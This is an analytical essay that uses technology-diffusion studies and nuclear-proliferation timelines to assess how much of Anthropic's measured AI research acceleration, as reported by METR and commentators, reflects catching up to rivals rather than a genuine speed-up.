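Few countries recorded when their first steamship or telephone arrived, so Comin and Hobijn had to infer the dates. Use of a new technology rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably began recently. A 2008 version of the paper put the average lag at 47 years. In that version, they got plausible and precise dates for 836 of the 1,278 country-technology pairs they tried. For steam and motor merchant ships, they estimated dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

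The delay between a technology's invention and its adoption in a country was 4.3 years shorter for each decade later the technology was invented. Steamships and railways took about a century to reach half the countries in the sample, while personal computers and the internet took less than 15 years. Comin and Hobijn note that this trend can't go on forever.

A larger study, *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), gives similar results. It covered 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag ranged from 119 years for steam and motor ships to 2 years for 4G mobile networks. It was 56 years for solar power, counted from the first silicon solar cell in 1954, and 37 years for electric cars, counted from a 1973 General Motors prototype. Both lags would be shorter if counted from when the technology became affordable.

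Some of the shortening is an artefact of the data. Norway introduced 4G in 2009 and the figures end in 2023, so no country in the study could have a lag of more than 14 years. Countries that still lacked 4G aren't counted. But Comin and Hobijn found that lags were shrinking at almost the same rate among technologies invented before 1950, which had far longer to spread. So the trend is probably real, though somewhat exaggerated.

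Early adoption doesn't mean wide use. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use technologies about 53 percent as intensively as advanced ones, though the figure is only 24 percent for cars and 135 percent for 4G. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries' use of a typical technology converges by about 4 percent a year, and three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. However, Comin and Mestieri (2013) report in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?* that over two centuries, the levels of use that rich and poor countries eventually reach have moved further apart, even as poor countries began adopting technologies sooner.

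We can also learn almost nothing from these lags about who can make the technology. The 4G figures measure how many people live within reach of a network, and a phone company can buy the whole network from abroad. A country can therefore be two years behind in using 4G and have no prospect of building it. Similarly, people can use a new AI model on the day of its release in countries where no company could train one. Comin and Hobijn's data offers some evidence of how quickly AI will spread, but not of how quickly a second developer will match the first.

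### A test case: the atomic bomb

Nuclear weapons are a better test, because a country that wants them usually has to make them itself. After August 1945, every government also knew that a bomb was possible. If followers mainly needed that knowledge, later projects should have been faster than the American one.

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, the political scientist Jacques Hymans lists 17 countries that firmly decided to build a bomb. Ten succeeded. The table shows the number of years from that decision to the first successful test or, in a few cases, to working but untested weapons.

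| Country | Year of decision | Years to a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 |
| Britain | 1946 | 6 |
| France | 1954 | 6 |
| China | 1955 | 9 |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 |
| India | 1964 | 10 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 |

In Hymans's list of nuclear weapons projects, no follower was as fast as the pioneer. Every project that began before 1970 succeeded, but only three of the ten that began later did, and those took about 17 years on average. Libya gave up after 33 years, and Iran had been trying for about 25 years without producing a bomb when Hymans compiled the list. He warns that such lists are unreliable because governments hide what they are doing, but other lists show the same trend.

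Nuclear weapons projects slowed down, although experts had predicted that they would speed up. In 1976 the strategist Thomas Schelling wrote that within 10 or 15 years, even comparatively non-industrial countries would be able to make a bomb without much difficulty. In 2009 Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear programme, wrote that any well-industrialised society with enough money, talent and determination could make one in less than three years. They reasoned, correctly, that secrets leak and technology spreads.

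The later followers were slower partly because most of them, unlike most of the early ones, weren't rich industrial countries. Germany and Japan, which might have been quick, didn't try. So Reed and Stillman's claim is untested rather than wrong, and the table doesn't show that a bomb became harder for any given country to build.

### Why knowing it was possible wasn't enough

The hardest step is usually getting the material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A country can know exactly how a bomb works and still need years to produce enough of either. Of the countries on Hymans's list, only India had separated material readily available when its project began, and its project still took ten years.

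Iraq shows that money alone doesn't solve this problem. It spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade and produced no highly enriched uranium. Iraq also lacked more than material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it tried to make a single bomb within months from uranium that France and Russia had supplied earlier, and made almost no progress.

Iraq also lacked a working organisation. Hymans argues in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* that projects succeed when leaders let scientists and engineers make the technical decisions, and fail when politicians interfere. In Iraq, distrustful and domineering leaders gradually destroyed the scientists' initial enthusiasm. General Nie Rongzhen, who ran China's bomb project, put expertise ahead of political loyalty and finished three years before the target date. China's nuclear submarine project lost years to the Cultural Revolution, when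 the authorities sent scientists to work on farms.

The theory explains some things that wealth doesn't. On average, the countries that failed were considerably richer when they started than those that succeeded. But Hymans classifies the projects knowing how they ended. By his own account, China had the wrong kind of institutions, and he attributes its success to the brilliance of one general. With only 17 cases, the theory would be hard to disprove.

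Good management also matters because much of the necessary knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't fully write it down. The know-how that protected the innovators Mansfield studied was tacit too. A team loses this knowledge when members leave or are too frightened to point out mistakes. Related experience is a poor substitute for it. Most countries that began after 1970 had already run a research reactor for years, yet they took much longer than the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, which started with almost no experience of nuclear energy.

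Secrecy had a limited effect on how fast followers built nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American project and still took four years to match it. Most of the original scientific secrets were public by the time later countries were struggling to build a bomb. International controls can't explain much of the early slowdown either, since inspections were weak until the 1990s and missed Iraq's huge project until after the 1991 Gulf War.

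### Which conditions hold between AI developers?

Followers in these cases were fast when they could get both the knowledge and the materials, and had an organisation able to use them. AI developers have unusually good access to knowledge, partly because they can train their models on answers from a rival's model. A chemical company could analyse a competitor's product, but its staff couldn't learn how to make the product that way.

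Computer chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, and many followers have too few of them. But a developer with half the chips can still train a somewhat weaker model, or take longer over it, while a country with half the uranium needed for a bomb can't build one. A shortage of chips should therefore delay followers more often than it stops them. Organisation is harder to judge from outside. DeepSeek clearly had a capable team, but xAI's difficulty in using its own data centre suggests that in AI, too, companies can buy equipment faster than they learn to use it.

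The biggest difference is that the AI frontier moves much faster than the targets earlier followers chased. A country building a bomb like the one tested in 1945 has a fixed target, and one catching up with American income has a target that doubles only about every 35 years. An AI developer can copy existing models quickly and cheaply and still always be second, like the imitator with the shorter development times.

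History also suggests caution about which followers to count. Estimates of the lag in AI usually compare the frontier with the best open-weight or Chinese model at the time, whichever company made it. That is like measuring how fast poor countries catch up by looking only at Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Looking at the best follower is right for a government that wants to know when somebody will match the leader. But it is far too optimistic for predicting how a particular company will do, because it leaves out companies that fell behind or gave up.

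## How much of the measured acceleration is catching up?

Japan's growth slowed as its income approached the American level. An AI developer that speeds up by catching up with its rivals should also slow down once it reaches them.

Suppose the frontier gains 10 points a year, and a follower 10 points behind has been gaining at the same rate. If the follower then copies a few methods and catches up over the next year, it gains 20 points. Anyone who looks only at the follower's scores will see its pace double, although the frontier is moving no faster than before.

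If the follower was only catching up, its pace should fall back towards 10 the following year, because it has nobody left to copy. If it has become faster at research, it should keep gaining 20 and pull ahead.

The same example also limits how much catching up can explain. Over any period,

$$\text{follower's gain} = \text{rival's gain} + D_0 - D_1$$

where $D_0$ is how far behind the follower was at the start and $D_1$ is how far behind it is at the end (negative if it is ahead). In the example, 20 = 10 + 10 − 0. Catching up can never explain more extra progress than $D_0$, the distance the follower had to make up.

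### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best-documented acceleration in AI is Anthropic's. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

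The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which also covers models the company hasn't released. METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speed-up (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) comes from this index. According to Zvi, this means Anthropic made about two years of progress, at its old pace, in one year. METR's overall judgement, which also draws on evidence it couldn't publish, is that the pace is roughly double that of March 2024 to October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

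METR credits AI with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can check very little of this. METR writes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. AECI also relies on well-specified tasks that a program or a language model can grade. According to the Associated Press, METR warned that Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, which would make the recent pace look faster.

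The estimate also depends on how METR analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4, just below the interval for Anthropic alone. So the choice of models matters at least as much as the noise in the scores.

Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations for that drop. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. Anthropic catching up to its rivals would produce the same drop, even if every score were accurate. If rivals were ahead of Anthropic in October 2025, including them raises the frontier on that date, which makes the trend steeper before then and shallower afterward.

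### How far behind was Anthropic?

Naam writes that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public record came from catching up to the frontier. Because there is a limit to catching up, we can check how much of the acceleration it explains.

In the year to October 2026, Anthropic made progress that would have taken about 1.9 years at its old pace. If its rivals had been moving at that same old pace and kept to it, they made one year of progress. For catching up to explain all of the extra 0.9 years, Anthropic would have had to be almost eleven months behind them in October 2025.

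Anthropic almost certainly wasn't that far behind. In November 2025 it released Claude Opus 4.5, whose time horizon on METR's revised tasks was 5 hours 20 minutes, compared with 3 hours 34 minutes for GPT-5. Amodei has said that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months behind, catching up explains 0.25 years of the 0.9, or a little over a quarter.

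The remaining 0.65 years would then have put Anthropic nearly eight months ahead of its rivals by October 2026. That is hard to believe if the leading companies are still only a few months apart. A more likely explanation is that the rivals sped up too. If Anthropic went from three months behind to three months ahead, the sum is

$$0.9 = 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.4$$

with 0.25 for catching up, 0.25 for the new lead and 0.4 for extra progress that its rivals also made. The rivals' pace would then be 1.4 times what it was, which matches METR's result for all developers. The match is partly luck, since both three-month gaps are guesses and nobody has published the true ones on this index. But with any gaps of a few months, catching up explains some of Anthropic's acceleration and well under half of it.

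### Did the pace fall after Anthropic took the lead?

Anthropic took the lead in April 2026 with Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's acceleration had come mostly from catching up, its pace should have dropped over the following months, and each new model should have lowered METR's estimate.

According to Zvi, Anthropic's estimate of the speed-up instead rose from about 1.7, in an earlier model's safety report, to 1.9 when the company added its newest unreleased models.

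In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) tested whether the single large jump at Mythos Preview makes the whole trend look steeper, by having Claude redraw METR's chart in several ways. One version allows a one-time jump at Mythos and then fits a new line to later models. That line is still 1.63 times as steep as the line before the jump, or 1.69 times if it starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview, to give researchers time to learn to use it.

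This is the most direct test of the catching-up explanation, and the results mostly count against it. But the test isn't very powerful, because it covers only about half a year and a handful of models, and dprkay warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise. Dprkay's best guess is that the pace was about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently.

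The same charts show a follower effect inside Anthropic. Its Opus models, which are smaller than Mythos, have been gaining 34.8 points a year, while the Mythos line has been gaining 27 to 29. Those rates can't both last, because Opus would soon overtake the larger model. Dprkay suggests that Opus is catching up because Anthropic can now distil Mythos into it. This can't be the full explanation, because the newest Opus model is already close to the Mythos trend line. But someone who followed only the Opus models would overestimate how fast Anthropic's best models are improving.

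### The same speed-up, a year late

A follower can catch up in pace as well as in level. Suppose a leader discovers a training method that doubles its progress from 5 points a year to 10, and a follower adopts the method a year later. The follower's pace also doubles, and stays doubled after it reaches the leader's level, but the frontier has sped up only once.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suggests that Anthropic's recent acceleration was catching up. The frontier's ECI trend became about twice as steep in mid-to-late 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. That acceleration came almost entirely from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models show no sign of it. Anthropic's trend became about twice as steep only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, about twofold, at different times, whereas a second acceleration caused by AI, on top of the first, should have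 left the frontier moving four times as fast as it did originally. Nostalgebraist suggests that the later break may also be the result of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have scaled up later than OpenAI did.

This version is harder to refute because it predicts what METR saw, a lasting change of pace at one company without faster growth in total training compute. For example, a company could have moved computing power from pretraining to reinforcement learning. METR saw Anthropic's data on both, but the public can't because they are redacted. According to dprkay, one Anthropic researcher told METR that they favoured an explanation other than AI, but Anthropic redacted what it was.

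One reason to doubt nostalgebraist's account is that Anthropic doesn't seem to have been late in learning how to build reasoning models. Epoch AI had heard that Anthropic reproduced them within about two weeks of o1's announcement, although reproducing a method is much easier than training with it at full scale.

The second reason is that Anthropic's old pace looks like that of a company already benefiting from reasoning models. If the recent AECI trend is 29 points a year, as dprkay says, and that is 1.9 times the earlier trend, Anthropic was already gaining about 15 points a year before October 2025. By Epoch AI's figures, the frontier gained about 6 points a year before reasoning models and 14 afterwards. This comparison works only if AECI and the public index use the same scale. Nostalgebraist, using the public index, sees no such early speed-up at Anthropic. Someone with access to both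 sets of scores could quickly settle the disagreement.

### What happened at the other companies

If AI is speeding up research, it should do so wherever researchers have good AI. OpenAI and Google have coding agents about as good as Anthropic's, so their results help separate AI's effect from Anthropic's own history. Epoch AI had already found that capabilities improved faster with reasoning models, so the baseline has to be the period after 2024.

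| Models measured | Recent pace relative to earlier pace | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, including unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Zvi, quoting METR |
| Anthropic, after a one-time jump at Mythos | 1.6–1.7 | dprkay |
| All developers | 1.4 | Lorica |
| OpenAI since August 2025, relative to the frontier since late 2024 | About 1.2 | OpenAI's internal index and Epoch AI |

The last row is OpenAI's 16.4 points a year divided by Epoch AI's 14. This ratio is the roughest figure in the table because OpenAI calculated its rate on an internal version of the index. Google gives no comparable number, but it concluded in its October safety report that AI had not significantly accelerated its research as a whole.

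These figures suggest that the frontier has sped up by much less than Anthropic has. Anthropic's factor of 1.9 is an acceleration of 0.9, and the frontier's 1.4 is an acceleration of 0.4, so the difference is a little over half of Anthropic's acceleration. Some of that difference is catching up, some may come from how companies train for benchmarks, and some may be a real lead in using AI for research. A company could have such a lead if its agents were slightly better than its rivals' or its researchers used them more.

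OpenAI's nearly steady pace also doesn't prove that AI is contributing little there. Ideas get harder to find as a field advances, so a company may need more and more help just to keep up its old pace. METR's figure for Anthropic also includes models that nobody outside the company can use, whereas outsiders mostly see rivals' models only after release. Leaving out rivals' best unreleased models makes the rest of the field look slower.

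Using Anthropic's rate for the whole frontier moves the forecast date for a time horizon of one working year about four and a half months earlier. Getting there from 16 hours takes seven doublings, or about 24 months at one doubling every 105 days. At 1.4 times that pace it takes about 17 months, and at Anthropic's 1.9 times it takes about 13. The real difference may be smaller, because the 105-day figure already includes Mythos Preview.

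### When the fast company becomes the average

Growth across an industry can accelerate even when no single company's growth does. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* shows this with revenue. The leading companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Throughout this period, OpenAI's revenue grew three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rose, the combined growth rate moved closer to Anthropic's.

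For example, suppose one company starts with revenue of 100 and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10 and grows 10-fold a year. Their combined revenue grows 4.1-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.4-fold in the third, even though neither company's growth rate changes.

Todd asks whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold once it earns most of the revenue. If it can, the industry really is growing faster than before. If Anthropic grew by winning customers that OpenAI had already convinced to pay for AI, its growth will slow. The same question applies to capability, since the company that now leads caught up by improving faster than the frontier.

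### More experiments, more staff

Another possible cause of the acceleration, besides catching up and AI, is faster growth in spending and other research inputs. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano examined these inputs at Anthropic. According to Naam, they found that this faster growth appears to explain much of the acceleration, and they left open how much of the gain came from AI.

Others have made the same point less formally. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports that some sceptics thought Anthropic's capabilities were growing because its spending on compute was growing even faster. The newsletter's author works at OpenAI, and the two sceptics it names work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so none of them is neutral about Anthropic.

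This seems to contradict METR, which ruled out training compute. But companies also use computing power to test ideas before they train a final model, and METR's finding doesn't cover that. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, builds an argument on this gap. It uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress depends on research labor $L$, human or AI, and on the compute available for research, $C$:

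$$\text{pace} \propto L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}$$

If AI doubles the useful work that researchers do and compute stays the same, the pace of progress rises by a factor of $2^{0.55}$, or 1.46. But researchers then have twice as many ideas ready to test, so the company has a strong reason to double its research compute too. If it does, the pace doubles. On a logarithmic scale, labor then accounts for 55 percent of the increase and compute for 45 percent. Multiplying METR's 80 percent by labor's 55 percent reduces AI's direct share of the acceleration to 44 percent.

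Tadepalli assumes that a second batch of chips costs as much as the first. In practice, a company has to outbid others for extra chips or take them from paying customers. If the cost of compute rises steeply as the company buys more, it buys less, and AI accounts for more of the acceleration. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, AI's share reaches 80 percent only if the marginal cost of compute rises about 2.5-fold with each doubling.

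Part of this dispute is about wording. If Anthropic bought more compute because AI had given it more experiments worth running, AI was still a cause of the extra progress. The split between better agents and more compute matters for forecasting because a speed-up that depends on both will weaken if either stops growing. Better agents cost little to copy once they exist, whereas each doubling of research compute requires more chips, electricity and money.

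Hiring is another possible explanation for the acceleration. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, dprkay counts two who mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor. Dprkay guesses that the number of people working on capabilities grows 1.5- to 2-fold a year. But Anthropic was also hiring quickly before October 2025. Hiring would have to have sped up to explain an acceleration, and there is no public evidence that it did.

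Anthropic's code output provides a separate estimate of AI's contribution. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that coding agents more than doubled researchers' effective output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR disagree, and AI agents may well write longer code than people do.

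If Kwa is right, Greenblatt's formula gives a pace at least 1.46 times the old one with no extra compute, and at least 2 times with compute growing in step. Catching up can't explain this result, because the calculation doesn't use benchmark scores or a comparison with rivals. The result makes it hard to argue that AI had no effect on Anthropic's pace, but the assumption about code quality is too uncertain to decide between 1.4 and 1.9.

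### A threshold that a follower could cross

The distinction also affects Anthropic's safety policy, which has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that for the company to cross it, overall progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI was contributing much to research. The increase must also plausibly come from AI automating that research, rather than from more compute or other inputs.

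Shortly before METR's report came out, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this definition. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold by 15 July, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. METR also judged that the company's public August risk report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

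The follower in the example at the start of this section would meet the first condition because its own pace doubled. The second condition is meant to exclude it, but applying that condition requires the evidence that Anthropic redacted. Outsiders therefore have to trust the company and METR to distinguish a fast follower from an accelerating leader.

A company may still have good reason to treat the threshold as crossed, because if AI can double the pace of a company at or near the frontier, the danger is the same whether the old pace was typical or unusually slow. The old pace matters much more for forecasts, since the size of the acceleration depends on it.

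### Would a real acceleration keep growing?

If AI really has sped up frontier progress by 1.4 times, that speed-up could stay the same size, or it could compound as better AI speeds up the work of building better AI. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

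Wu (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, models this as a set of feedback loops. Each step in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 percent. The strength of the loop is the product of its elasticities. If a 1 percent improvement in AI makes research 0.5 percent more productive, and each 1 percent gain in research productivity improves AI by 0.6 percent, the loop returns 0.3 percent. For a single loop of strength $r$ below 1, the total effect of an initial gain of 1 is

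$$1 + r + r^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-r}$$

With $r = 0.3$, the gains run out at a total of 1.43, but if $r$ reaches 1, they never run out. Wu roughly calculates from existing data that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain themselves, though they appear to be getting stronger.

Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If that means $r$ is now between 0.1 and 0.2, the feedback adds only 11 to 25 percent to any initial gain.

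Both estimates depend on what researchers count as an improvement. Wu's model separates narrow ability at AI research benchmarks from broad ability at economically valuable work, because AI could get much better at the first without improving much at the second. METR's 1.9 comes from well-specified tasks, so it can't show whether broad ability has sped up as much. If it hasn't, Anthropic's agents will keep improving quickly at experiments a program can grade, while people will still have to decide which experiments are worth running.
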